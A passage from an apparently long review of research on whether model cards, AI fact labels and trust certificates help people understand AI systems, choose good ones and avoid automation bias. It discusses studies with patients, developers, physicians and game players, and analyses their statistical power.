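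The interviewees generally found the label quicker and easier to understand than the alternatives. One software developer liked it because it helped him "to land on a decision immediately". But they also misunderstood a lot of it. Fischer and colleagues counted 18 remarks that showed confusion about robustness, 15 about accuracy and 20 about how the overall rating was calculated. One person thought high robustness meant the model rarely hallucinated, but on this label it meant how well the model performed on images deliberately altered to cause errors. Another asked what a green rating meant for him.

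Eleven of the 16 interviewees had trained models themselves, and all had answered a public call for interviews about AI labels, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most people. If they misread a label with a handful of ratings, finding a document easy is poor evidence of having understood it. A reader who misunderstands a rating and decides immediately could be worse off than one who gives up on a difficult model card and stays cautious.

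A label may also change what people pay attention to. The interviewees talked more about energy use after seeing the label than they had when describing what they needed from AI, partly because the interviewers asked them how important each item on the label was. If the effect is real, though, a card that prominently displays average accuracy might draw attention away from the conditions in which the model fails.

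Shortening a model card could also affect trust. In a 2023 study, *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*, Vanessa Bracamonte and colleagues tested shorter and longer versions of a card on non-experts. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants found the longer versions less understandable and interpretable, but saw the AI as slightly less trustworthy with the short version. So a card that readers find clearer will not necessarily make them trust the model more. These results concern readers' impressions, and Fischer's interviews show that impressions of clarity can be wrong.

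Some changes seem to improve comprehension itself. Bogucka and colleagues cite work by Shen and colleagues on confusion matrices, tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer a model gives. Non-experts understood these tables significantly better when the researchers put the terms in context and used a flow chart to show the direction of reading. Bogucka and colleagues also cite evidence that people who are less comfortable with numbers understand risks better as frequencies than as percentages. A card for the toxicity classifier could therefore replace "a false discovery rate of 30%" with "of every 10 comments the model flags, 3 are harmless".

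### Better emails are not better reliance

The largest of these studies tested whether people could use what they had read. Bogucka and colleagues designed a one-page card that describes a particular use of AI, such as face recognition at a supermarket checkout, as well as the underlying model. It lists the system's benefits, its risks and ways to reduce them, the data it uses, the accuracy of its models and who to contact about problems. The researchers compared the card with a longer report covering the same subjects in more detail.

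The 235 participants were all in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who resembled the population in age, sex and race. Each wrote one email using the card and another using the report. The two emails were about different systems, the supermarket checkout and a camera that reads number plates in a car park. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee on whether to implement the system. Members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. Two of the researchers scored each email from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

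| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email quality with report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Time with report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Usability of report, out of 100 | 59 | 58 | 49 |
| Usability of card, out of 100 | 67 | 69 | 63 |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

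People read and wrote 17% to 25% faster with the card, and their emails scored more than a point higher, a large difference of about one standard deviation. The experts gained at least as much as the public. Still, 42% of the developers and compliance experts preferred the report. One developer found the card a little simple and suspected something was missing.

The scoring probably favoured the card somewhat. A good email had to be specific to the system, make a clear recommendation and discuss matters such as risks and ways to reduce them. The card lists these side by side in a table, so a participant could score well by following its layout. Every participant had either the card or the report, so the study compares two ways of presenting information and does not measure how much the card helped compared with reading nothing.

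More importantly for automation bias, the study could not measure overreliance or underreliance, because participants received no recommendations from an AI. They could support or oppose either system, and the raters judged how well they argued, not whether they had made the right choice.

A person could write an excellent email and still rely on the system badly. Suppose a card reports that the checkout identifies 98% of customers correctly. A shop manager can cite this figure and the risk of charging the wrong person in a well-argued case for installing the system. Later, a customer complains that the checkout charged someone else's account. The employee at the till has to decide whether this customer is among the 2% it misidentifies, and the figure barely helps. An employee who remembers the 98% may even be too quick to assume that the customer is mistaken. A warning about identical twins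 or poor light would be more useful, but only if the employee remembered it at that moment. The email writers, by contrast, had just read the card and had been paid to use it.

### What patients and the public ask for

Researchers have also asked people what they want in a model card. The answers only partly match what someone would need to judge an AI's recommendation.

Yoo, Stroud and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels*, interviewed 18 people with a history of heart problems and showed them prototype labels for two hypothetical products: a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and software that predicts low blood pressure during surgery. Each label had eight screens covering topics such as accuracy, limitations, regulatory status and whether the patient's own clinician recommended the product.

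Most of the patients liked the labels. Many said that the accuracy figures increased their trust, and one would probably not trust anything less than 75% accurate. Half mentioned regulatory status as a reason for trust or distrust. The watch app was labelled as cleared by the FDA. The surgical software was labelled as not authorised by the FDA, which made patients sceptical. Some seemed to stop assessing the watch app once they saw that it had been cleared. That is risky, because clearance does not mean that every alert is right. Yoo and colleagues warn that patients may also take clearance to mean that a product is free of risk or that its training data represent everyone.

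The accuracy figure was itself easy to misread. The summary screen gave the watch app an accuracy of 84%, based on a study of 400,000 people, but the number was really a positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right:

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{correct alerts}}{\text{all alerts}}$$

This does not show how many cases the app misses. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people wearing the watch, 100 have atrial fibrillation. If the app alerts 50 people and 42 of them have the condition, its positive predictive value is 84%, but it has missed 58 of the 100 cases. Its accuracy in the ordinary sense, the share of all wearers it classifies correctly, is over 99% because it is right about nearly all the healthy wearers. A patient who reads "84% accurate" might reasonably find the absence of an alert reassuring, which could lead to an error of omission. The label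 offered further measures behind a "read more" button, and four patients wanted to know more about the consequences of false alarms and missed cases.

Two patients would have preferred a doctor's explanation to a label. One of them expected to misinterpret the label and thought there was too much to read. Another patient's cardiologist gave him a heart monitor to wear for ten days and told him to press a button whenever he felt an irregular beat, but nobody explained that the device would check every beat automatically. He believed that he alone was responsible for catching dangerous beats and worried the whole time about missing one, which a single sentence on how the device worked could have prevented.

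In Michigan, researchers put the question to a larger group. *Building Trust* (2026) reports on five online meetings in 2024 with 159 residents, who studied a booklet beforehand and spent five and a half hours listening to presentations and discussing AI in health care. Afterwards 94% considered it fairly or very true that health systems should inform patients about their use of AI tools. Each participant also had 21 votes to divide among ten possible items for a label. The most popular were:

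- how the tool protects my privacy (500 votes);
- whether it works for all patients, regardless of characteristics such as race, age or disability (439);
- whether it meets industry standards for safety and effectiveness (432);
- how it is used in my care (422);
- whether it improves health (410).

If everyone used all their votes, an even split would have given each item about 334, so these preferences were not very strong. Privacy matters a lot to someone deciding whether to accept the use of AI at all, but it does not help them judge whether a particular diagnosis is right. The item on different groups of patients is more useful for judging a diagnosis, if the label names the groups for which the tool works less well. Many participants assumed that someone would check safety and effectiveness thoroughly before a hospital used the tool, which may be why these did not rank higher. Patients'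 requests therefore depend partly on what they believe regulators and hospitals already do.

Many participants found it hard to choose among the ten items because they considered all of them important, and some suggested adding others, such as who funded the tool and how it compares with ordinary care. They also worried that people wouldn't read a long label properly, and pointed out that patients who don't use their hospital's website might never see it. In a 2025 comment on labels for health AI, Gilbert, Adler and colleagues propose linking the short version to layers of more detailed information and testing it with users to improve it.

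## Effects on stated trust and on the choice of an AI system

A model card can change how readers feel about an AI system and whether they choose it, even if they only partly understand the card. Some researchers have asked people how much they trust a system, and others have observed which systems people choose. Few have gone on to observe whether people accept or reject the system's advice.

Higher trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Suppose a card raises the average trust rating of a model that is right 90% of the time from 3 to 4 out of 5, and another card does the same for a model that is right 60% of the time. Readers trust both models more but are no better at choosing between them. If the ratings had instead moved to 4 for the better model and 2 for the worse one, average trust would not have changed, even though the cards would have helped readers tell which model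 was better. To show that documentation helps, a study therefore has to include systems of different quality and describe them truthfully, and few studies of trust do both.

### Downloads

Liang and colleagues tested whether better cards attract more users. They added new cards, averaging almost 600 words, to 42 of the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. These 42 models were created in 2021 or 2022 and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. The researchers uploaded 26 of the new cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the following week. For comparison, they randomly picked 92 models that met the same conditions and left their pages unchanged. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before each upload with those in the three weeks after.

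| | Change in weekly downloads | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First batch (26 models) | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Comparison models, same weeks | +2.4% | +0.5% to +4.4% |
| Second batch (16 models) | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |
| Comparison models, same weeks | No significant change | |

The first batch did no better than the models without new cards, but the second did much better. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, which isn't representative of either batch.

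Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This isn't very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both uploads, on 24 November, and should have reduced downloads of the comparison models too. They also note that the sample was small, which seems a better explanation. With 16 models, a few that happened to become popular that month could account for much of the rise.

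Even a reliable rise in downloads would not show that developers were choosing better, because a long card may simply make a model look well maintained. Informative cards should also prevent some downloads. For example, some cards on Hugging Face warn that a summarisation model may ignore the end of a long document, which should lead a developer who works with long documents to choose a different model. If another developer then downloads the model because the card shows that it suits short news articles, both developers have chosen better but the download count is unchanged.

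A better test would check whether downloads shifted towards the models that performed best, or towards those that suited each developer's task. Liang and colleagues reported only the average change in downloads, and download counts don't show whether developers kept the models.

### Trust among people who build models

The person who decides whether a model is good enough for a company to deploy is more likely to read its documentation than the employee who later receives the model's recommendations. In *Trust in AutoML*, Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020) studied this decision with 20 students who had experience of machine learning. AutoML software builds models by automatically trying many ways of preparing the data and many types of model. This saves work, but the person responsible for the result may have little idea how the software arrived at it.

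Each student reviewed two packets of screenshots from AutoAI, an IBM product, which had produced four models for deciding on loan applications. The basic packet contained several measures of accuracy, tables of each kind of error, and a chart of the inputs that mattered most. For ten students, the fuller packet added a set of charts showing how the values of each input were distributed, with written explanations. For the other ten, it added a diagram of how the software had turned the original inputs into new ones, a step known as feature engineering.

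| | Basic packet | Fuller packet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the software, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Would deploy one of the models | 3 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

These are very large changes for one extra exhibit. Both packets gave the same types of performance results, and neither addition was a new test of the models. The charts might have helped a careful student spot a problem in the data, but finding one should have made some students less willing to deploy.

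The students' own rankings make the feature engineering diagram even harder to defend as a reason for trust. In the same session, they sorted 27 items of information by how important each was for trusting an AutoML system, and they ranked performance measures first and knowing how the software had engineered features 25th. Yet nine of the ten students who saw the diagram would have deployed a model, compared with seven of the ten who saw the charts, which illustrated information the students ranked near the top. That difference could easily be chance, but the diagram did not do worse. Perhaps almost any sign of openness reassures people, whether or not it bears on how well the model works.

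The preference may have other explanations. Every student saw both packets, so many could probably guess which one the researchers expected them to prefer. The students were not professional data scientists, and they would not have had to answer to a bank if a model turned out to be bad. Drozdal and colleagues did not include a deliberately faulty model, so the study can't show whether the extra information would have raised trust in that model just as much. If so, the information would make a company more likely to deploy a bad model.

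### What patients respond to on a label

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) varied eight items on a label, each with two versions, to find out which ones raise trust. They showed 340 US patients labels for a fictional smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation and told them to imagine that their own health care provider had recommended it.

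In the first of two experiments, participants saw 16 pairs of labels. For each pair, they chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use. The table shows how many percentage points each item added to the probability that participants would choose a device.

| Change to the label | Trust | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mentions regulatory approval | +19.3 | +13.3 |
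| High instead of low performance | +16.6 | +14.9 |
| Mentions that a clinician checks the results | +15.5 | +17.9 |
| Mentions the benefit over usual care | +14.1 | +15.6 |
| Data sharing is opt-in instead of opt-out | +9.0 | +10.9 |
| Mentions endorsement by medical experts | +7.3 | +9.0 |
| External instead of internal validation | +2.8 | +3.6 |
| Proactive instead of reactive safety checks | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.7 (not significant) |

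When one device detected atrial fibrillation better than another, patients tended to trust the better one. A label that states performance honestly can therefore direct trust towards good devices, at least when people compare two side by side.

Internal validation tests a model on data from the same source as its training data, while external validation uses data from a different source. External results are a much better guide to whether the performance stated on the label will hold for a new group of patients, yet they had little effect on people's choices. Zhu and colleagues suggest that validation, safety checks and privacy rules were too abstract for patients to connect with their own care. Phrases such as "tested and evaluated" may also have reassured people whichever version they read.

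Privacy mattered less in this experiment than the Michigan vote described earlier might suggest. But the Michigan residents were choosing which subjects a label should cover, while every label in this experiment covered privacy and only the policy differed. People may care a lot that some privacy protection exists but less about its exact form.

Labels also had less effect on people who found health information hard to read. High performance made participants with high health literacy 21 percentage points more likely to choose a device for their own care, but those with low health literacy only 8 points more likely. Knowing that a clinician would check the results raised willingness to use the device by 30 points among people aged 55 or over, more than twice the effect in younger groups.

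In the second experiment, participants rated four labels one at a time, which is closer to how a patient encounters a new device. The benefit over usual care had mattered in the paired comparisons, but here it had no clear effect on trust or on intention to use the device. Regulatory approval, high performance and a clinician's oversight still raised intention to use the device. Only high performance and expert endorsement clearly made people more likely to agree that they would trust its results.

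Approval also reduced the odds that someone would want a second opinion by 37%, and oversight by a clinician reduced them by 25%. This makes sense for oversight, because a clinician who checks the results already provides a kind of second opinion, but approval does not mean that a particular alert is right. The labels paired approval with both high and low performance, and the 37% is an average over the two, so patients may have been reassured about the poorer devices as well as the better ones. If real patients react like this, a true statement about approval could discourage the checks that catch errors.

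Participants gave all of these answers about an imaginary watch, without wearing it or receiving an alert. Most of them (78%) had at least a bachelor's degree.

### Coloured labels and certificates

A patient reading Zhu's labels could see the claims, but some proposed labels replace all such details with a single rating. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested a traffic-light label on 100 German speakers living in Germany and Austria. They rated invented brands of smart fridges and voice assistants, each with either no label or a red, yellow or green light. Pfeuffer told participants that the colour reflected how well a product met seven criteria for trustworthy AI from the European Commission, but not how she had combined the criteria or where the thresholds between colours lay.

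Trust, acceptance and the intention to use the product all rose from red to yellow to green. Participants were also willing to pay more for a product with a better light. Short advertising slogans had no effect on any of these ratings, and the lights did not change what people thought of the brands.

Pfeuffer assigned the colours to the products at random to separate the effect of the label from that of the product. Participants therefore trusted a green product more even though nothing about it justified this. The experiment shows that people believe such labels, and presumably they would believe a mistaken one just as readily. In an earlier study, Pfeuffer had used the same traffic light to stand for data security and privacy alone, and trust followed the colour there too, so the colour seems to have mattered more than what the light measured.

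People who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly reacted more strongly to the labels. They trusted products with green labels more, and products with red labels less, than other participants did.

Participants rated products with no label about the same as those with a yellow light. If the label were voluntary, the maker of a product that deserved a red light would benefit from leaving it off, because buyers would treat the product as average. Pfeuffer therefore argues for making labels compulsory. The same problem applies to model cards. If readers assume that a model whose card has no limitations section is about average, a developer who admits to serious limitations puts the model at a disadvantage.

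Under most existing schemes, a product either has a certificate or does not. Evidence on whether certificates raise trust is mixed. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, found in a survey that labels increased people's trust and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, they found that labels could ease worries about data protection, but that worries about model performance were harder to address. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally did not affect trust in an AI system, although trust increased if participants trusted the issuing institution. Participants most wanted seals that verified the system, but they understood this type of seal least.

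A later experiment led by Wischnewski let people use the system after seeing whether it was certified. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, an AI consultancy's summary of the study, reports that 644 people worked with an AI that identified bacterial infestations. Before using it, those with a certified system rated their trust in it at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 for those with an uncertified one. They also reported being slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). They had not yet used the system, so the certificate could only raise their trust whether or not the system was reliable.

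After people had used the AI, its reliability became the main influence on their trust, and the certificate no longer had a direct effect. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, which lowered their trust in it. Users could discover how good the system was in this task, but a doctor may not learn for months that a recommendation was wrong, and the certificate could continue to reduce vigilance until then.

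The summary also reports that, when the AI was unreliable, certification made people more likely to correct a wrong first judgement after right advice. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance. But the measure leaves out cases where the advice was wrong, and the certificate may have made people follow that advice more often too.

### Choosing between good and bad systems

In what economists call a "market for lemons", buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, created such a market for AI systems, which let them observe whether information moved people towards the good ones. Their 330 participants judged 30 cases: ten images of skin that might show cancer, ten loan applications, and ten hotel reviews that might be fake. For each case they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems.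 They then learned whether the answer was right, and each right answer earned a small bonus.

Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers replaced the systems after every case so that nobody could find a good one and keep using it. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad, and participants did not know how many.

Some participants saw only the names of the systems. Others also saw an accuracy figure for each, which was roughly 65% or 90%. Every good system had the higher figure, but so did a third of the bad ones. The researchers wanted to imitate developers who advertise impressive test results that do not carry over to real use. A low figure was therefore a sure sign of a bad system, while a high one was only a hint of a good one. How strong a hint depended on the market:

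$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{high figure}) = \frac{\text{share of good systems}}{\text{share of good systems} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \text{share of bad systems}}$$

If six of the ten systems are bad, this is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two in three. The next table gives the expected share of right answers from two ways of choosing a system.

| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high figure is good | Right answers, system chosen at random | Right answers, system with a high figure |
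| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 88% | 68% | 81% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% | 65% |
| 9 | 25% | 23% | 34% |

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to get about 55% right on their own. The figures should therefore have mattered most when six systems were bad, because they made using the AI a better choice than relying on one's own judgement, when it would otherwise have been a worse one.

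Participants chose bad systems less often in all three markets when they saw the figures. Without the figures, they gave cases to bad systems about as often as if they had chosen at random. Seeing the figures also led to about 1.2 more correct decisions in every ten when three systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six were bad. When nine were bad, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, partly because most systems with a high figure in that market were also bad.

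The accuracy figures in this experiment were related to the systems' quality, unlike the coloured light on an invented fridge, and they moved people towards better systems instead of making every system more attractive. They were also much easier to use than a model card, since each system had a single number that participants could see when they chose. The figures never made a good system look bad. Developers outside the experiment don't have to provide such figures, and few of the model cards on Hugging Face report any evaluation.

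The figures did not help people decide whether to use AI at all. Participants used it about equally often with and without the figures. On average they handed over about 60% of cases when three systems were bad, 48% when six were and 33% when nine were. The share rightly fell as the number of bad systems rose, but not nearly far enough. With nine bad systems, even someone who always picked a system with a high figure would have done better deciding alone. Participants also underestimated how many of the systems were bad.

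The experiment also did not test automation bias in the sense of accepting a wrong recommendation, because participants who handed over a case did not see the AI's answer until it was final. They could avoid a bad system, but they could not reject a good system's wrong answers, which occurred in one case out of ten.

Nine of the ten AI systems offered to a final group of 30 participants were bad, but the participants saw ratings of each system's accuracy and data quality, which together identified the good one with certainty. They chose it nearly every time they used AI, and they made about three more right decisions in ten than people in the same market who saw only the systems' names. But they handed only 57.7% of their cases to AI. They lost about 147 coins each by deciding the rest themselves, which is the bonus for roughly five right answers out of 30. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence,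 a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but did not test which was responsible.

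## Experiments in which people read a model description before working with an AI

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment on whether reading a full model card helps people follow an AI's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. In one study, people read a full card and then worked with an AI, but the AI flew an aircraft in a game and gave no advice. Other researchers measured how people responded to advice but replaced the card with short videos, a few sentences or a lesson, so none of these studies shows that a full card reduces automation bias.

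### A six-page card for an AI teammate

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) is the study with the full card. Each participant flew a reconnaissance aircraft around a map on a computer screen while an AI flew a second one. The team had four minutes to find out which targets were hostile and what weapons the hostile ones had. They could identify targets from a safe distance, but to identify a weapon, one of them had to fly within its range and risk damage. Participants could leave the AI in automatic mode, set its priorities (what to look for and where on the map), or steer its aircraft themselves.

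The 60 participants came from a university, and 55 of them had at some point played video games for more than five hours a week. One group of 20 read a six-page document inspired by model cards. It described how the AI planned its path and made decisions, its strengths and weaknesses, and its technical details. Another 20 played a practice round with the AI instead. The last 20 learned only that the AI would help them search and how to give it commands. Everyone then played four rounds.

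| | Six-page card | Practice round | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Standard deviation | 140 | 253 | 236 |
| Quiz on the AI's behaviour, out of 3 | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

After the last round, participants took a quiz that asked what the AI would do in three situations. Card readers gave 37 correct answers out of 60 and the group with neither card nor practice gave 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.37). If all three questions had two possible answers, as the published example does, guessing would also have produced about 30 correct answers.

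One question was whether the AI would favour a quarter of the map that had six more targets than the others. It would not, because its rule required at least seven more. Only 9 of the 20 card readers answered correctly, although their card covered the AI's decision-making algorithms. Most participants thought the formulas behind the AI's priorities were too complex to be useful during the game.

People who read the card overrode the AI more than the other two groups did (p = 0.031) and used automatic mode less (p = 0.025), although all three groups spent more than 70% of the time with the AI following priorities they had set. Six people from the card group and the group that had neither a card nor practice said they had avoided automatic mode because they didn't understand it and didn't want to experiment in rounds that counted. The practice group had been able to try it safely, and eight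 of them found it effective, compared with two people in the other groups. Trying automatic mode seems to have reassured people more than reading about it.

Card readers nevertheless gave the AI the most dangerous job, identifying the weapons, which made sense because its aircraft could take more damage than theirs. The card and practice groups both did this more than the third group, especially in the first two rounds, before the third group began to discover the strategy. Many card readers left the weapons entirely to the AI. This reliably earned about 1,300 points, 600 for identifying every target and 700 for an undamaged aircraft. The team could earn more only by finishing early, which required the human to identify some weapons too. The best players managed this, but many others lost more points through damage than they gained.

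This caution probably explains why card readers' scores varied less, although the difference in spread was not significant either (p = 0.18). It also shows why a single measure of reliance can mislead, because after reading the card people relied on the AI less for choosing where to go and more for taking risks.

The card seems to have helped by telling players that the AI's aircraft was tougher than their own. Players could act on this in every round without working out whether the AI was right about a particular target. In interviews, nine of the 20 card readers mentioned the value of knowing the AI's strengths and weaknesses, compared with four of the other 40 participants. But eight card readers said it took them a round or two to put what they had read into practice.

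Unlike most AI advisers, the AI in this game never recommended an answer that could be right or wrong, so the study could not measure overreliance or underreliance. It also followed fixed rules, so its card could describe exactly what it would do in a given situation, which a card for a medical model cannot do. If card readers could not predict a rule-based agent much better than people who had read nothing, it seems optimistic to expect them to predict a neural network's mistakes. However, players had to remember the card while steering an aircraft, whereas someone reviewing loan applications at a desk could consult it.

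### More information, more agreement

*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) measured how often people accept wrong recommendations. Its 175 adult participants tried to tell similar animals apart, such as leopards and jaguars, and judged which of two photographs showed more people. Each participant answered some questions without AI, some with only a recommendation, some with a recommendation and four optional videos, and some with a recommendation and the same four videos, which they had to watch.

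Three of the videos covered the training data, the model's architecture, and its accuracy on that type of image, which are all subjects found in a model card. The fourth showed the model's output for the current question, such as the probability it gave to each animal. The four videos together lasted less than two minutes.

| | Animals | Crowds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers without AI | 58.7% | 71.9% |
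| Right recommendations accepted | 90.7% | 90.4% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| Change in agreement with optional videos | +2.2 points | +2.8 points |
| Change in agreement with compulsory videos | +3.7 points | +8.0 points |

On the crowd questions where the model was wrong, seeing its recommendation roughly halved people's accuracy. They answered correctly 71.4% of the time without the recommendation and 35.4% of the time with it.

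The videos did not improve people's accuracy, even on wrong recommendations that came with a warning sign, such as a blurred photograph or two nearly equal probabilities. Agreement with the AI rose in both tasks, though only the eight-point rise with compulsory videos about crowds was clearly more than chance (p = 0.007). The model's stated accuracy ranged from 72% to 93% depending on the type of image, but people who watched the accuracy videos did not follow the model more where the figure was higher. Perhaps seeing any figure reassured them, much as extra charts reassured the students reviewing AutoML software.

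Suresh and colleagues also report that people who had watched any of the four videos agreed with the AI more than people who had not. This is weaker evidence because some viewers had chosen to watch and may have differed from those who did not.

The experiment probably makes greater agreement look more harmful than it would usually be. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong, while the videos truthfully reported much higher accuracy on ordinary images. Someone who could identify only 59% of the animals and believed the video had good reason to follow every recommendation. If the videos raised acceptance of right and wrong recommendations equally, by eight points, the gains and losses would cancel out in this experiment. With a model that was right 80% of the time, the same change would add 4.8 correct decisions in every 100:

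$$0.8 \times 8 - 0.2 \times 8 = 4.8$$

The real gain would probably be smaller, because people already accepted about 90% of the right recommendations and had little room to accept more.

Participants used some of the warning signs without help. In the animal task, they rejected 28.4% of wrong recommendations when the model was nearly undecided and 15.4% when everything looked normal. The video showing the probabilities should have made this sign easier to notice. After watching it, people in that task who had scored well on a maths and logic test tended to reject more of these recommendations, while people with low scores tended to accept more. Most of these differences were not significant, so they are only weak evidence that the same information can make some readers more cautious and others more trusting.

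It would be hard to match model cards to readers by asking them how much they know about machine learning. Among people who scored low on the researchers' machine learning test, self-ratings were spread almost evenly across all five levels, from no knowledge to expert. More of them called themselves experts than people in the medium- or high-scoring groups did.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes a more encouraging experiment by Chiang and colleagues, who gave people a brief lesson on how a model's performance can vary between different kinds of data. The lesson reduced overreliance on the model in cases unlike its training data. Of the interventions that have reduced automation bias, this is perhaps the closest to a model card, but the lesson made a single point, which a reader of a full card might easily miss. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026)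 also got people to follow fewer wrong recommendations with a short message about errors. Both interventions told people when or how often to doubt the AI, while two of the four videos in *Misplaced Trust* explained how the AI was built.

### The same advice with a different description

A description of how a model was built can itself affect how users judge the model. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description* with 42 students from computer science courses. Each student did a practice job interview over Zoom and, some days later, rated six of their answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for anxiety. They then read a description of an AI and rated 12 answers, including the same six, while seeing scores attributed to the AI. There was no AI, and trained researchers had produced all of those scores.

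Half of the students read that a graduate student had built the model using a decision tree (a simple type of model) and 150 interview transcripts from the university. The other half read that Meta had built it from RoBERTa, a neural network for language, using 63 million news articles and over 100 interview transcripts. The descriptions ended by listing the model's complexity as "Basic" and "Advanced", respectively. Students had to pass a short quiz on the description before continuing, so they must have taken it in, which can't be assumed of most people who read model cards.

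Students who read the advanced description gave ratings closer to the AI's (p = 0.007) and moved their earlier ratings further towards the AI's (p = 0.004). They also agreed more with the AI's written feedback and were more willing to apply it in future interviews. Both groups received scores produced in the same way, so these differences came from the description.

Accurate details of the same kinds on a model card can still make people more receptive to a wrong answer. The model described as basic even had more interview transcripts, which were the most relevant data for this task. Still, it was reasonable to expect more from the advanced model, since large language networks usually handle text better than decision trees. Chu and colleagues did not plant any wrong scores, so we can't tell from their experiment whether one group agreed too much or the other too little. The experiment also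 compared two descriptions without including a group that read neither.

Technical details seemed to matter less to doctors in another experiment. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, asked 420 US physicians to imagine treating a patient with a fictional tool called MedAssist. Some read five sentences about how to use the tool and which patient records it relied on. Others read ten sentences, which also covered where developers had built and trained it, the training data, and its AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases. The extra sentences had no significant effect on the doctors' confidence or on how much they thought the tool improved care.

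Their hypothetical decisions to treat the patient did not differ significantly either, but this comparison could have missed a change in reliance. MedAssist recommended treatment to some doctors and advised others against it, and the analysis did not separate the two groups. If the longer description had made doctors follow the tool more, the first group would have treated more often and the second less often, and the two changes would largely have cancelled out. The doctors also rated how far they had relied on MedAssist or on their own examination, and the amount of information made no significant difference to these ratings. The ratings are more relevant to reliance, but they are self-reports about an imaginary case.

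### Finding no effect and showing that there is none

A study may find no significant effect because what it tested is useless or because it had too few participants to detect a useful effect. A confidence interval helps tell these apart, because it gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

In the aircraft game, card readers scored 12 points more than people with neither card nor practice. If the published standard deviations describe the spread between participants, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −113 to +137 points, or from a 9% drop to an 11% rise. With 20 people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least 0.9 standard deviations. Here that is about 176 points, as much as a team would earn by identifying 18 more of the 60 targets. Bowers and colleagues write that they refuted their hypothesis that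 familiarisation would raise scores. That claim is too strong because, although they found no effect, their study could not rule out one large enough to matter.

Showing that there is no meaningful effect takes a larger study. The researchers first have to decide the smallest effect that would matter, and then collect enough data to rule it out. If that were a 5% change in score, they would need about 160 people per group to have a good chance of ruling out both an increase and a decrease of that size.

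The same problem affects the finding that the advanced description changed students' ratings but not their trust in the AI (p = 0.27). Chu and colleagues suggest that such descriptions may influence reliance without influencing trust. But with 21 people per group, the chance of detecting a moderate difference of half a standard deviation is only about 35%, although they report a statistical power of 0.74 for the trust comparison. Trust was somewhat higher in the advanced group and could well have risen along with agreement. The statistically significant effects may also be smaller than reported, because small studies that find an effect tend to overestimate it.

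The study of doctors gives more informative null results because it was ten times as large. Doctors rated on a five-point scale whether MedAssist had improved their care, and the longer description raised their ratings by 0.04 points (95% confidence interval roughly −0.15 to +0.23, calculated from the published p-value). Adding five sentences of this kind is therefore unlikely to change that rating much. The evidence is less clear for doctors' confidence in their own decision, which rose by 0.14 points. This increase was no longer significant after Kim and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes (adjusted p = 0.072).

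With so few wrong recommendations per participant, overreliance is particularly hard to measure precisely. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \times \frac{1 + (m-1)\rho}{m}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rates of overreliance without and with a card, and $m$ is the number of wrong recommendations each person sees. The last term, $\rho$, is how similar one person's responses are to each other, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The factor of 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

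The invented card from the start of this report cut overreliance from 72% to 60%. If each participant judges 15 cases, four of them with wrong recommendations, and $\rho$ is 0.2, a study needs almost 100 people per group to detect this fall. With 20 per group, it could reliably detect only a fall of about 26 percentage points or more. The card also raised underreliance from 7% to 20%, which a study could detect with fewer than 30 people per group because each participant sees 11 right recommendations. A small study could therefore easily detect the harm from increased underreliance but miss the benefit of reduced overreliance.

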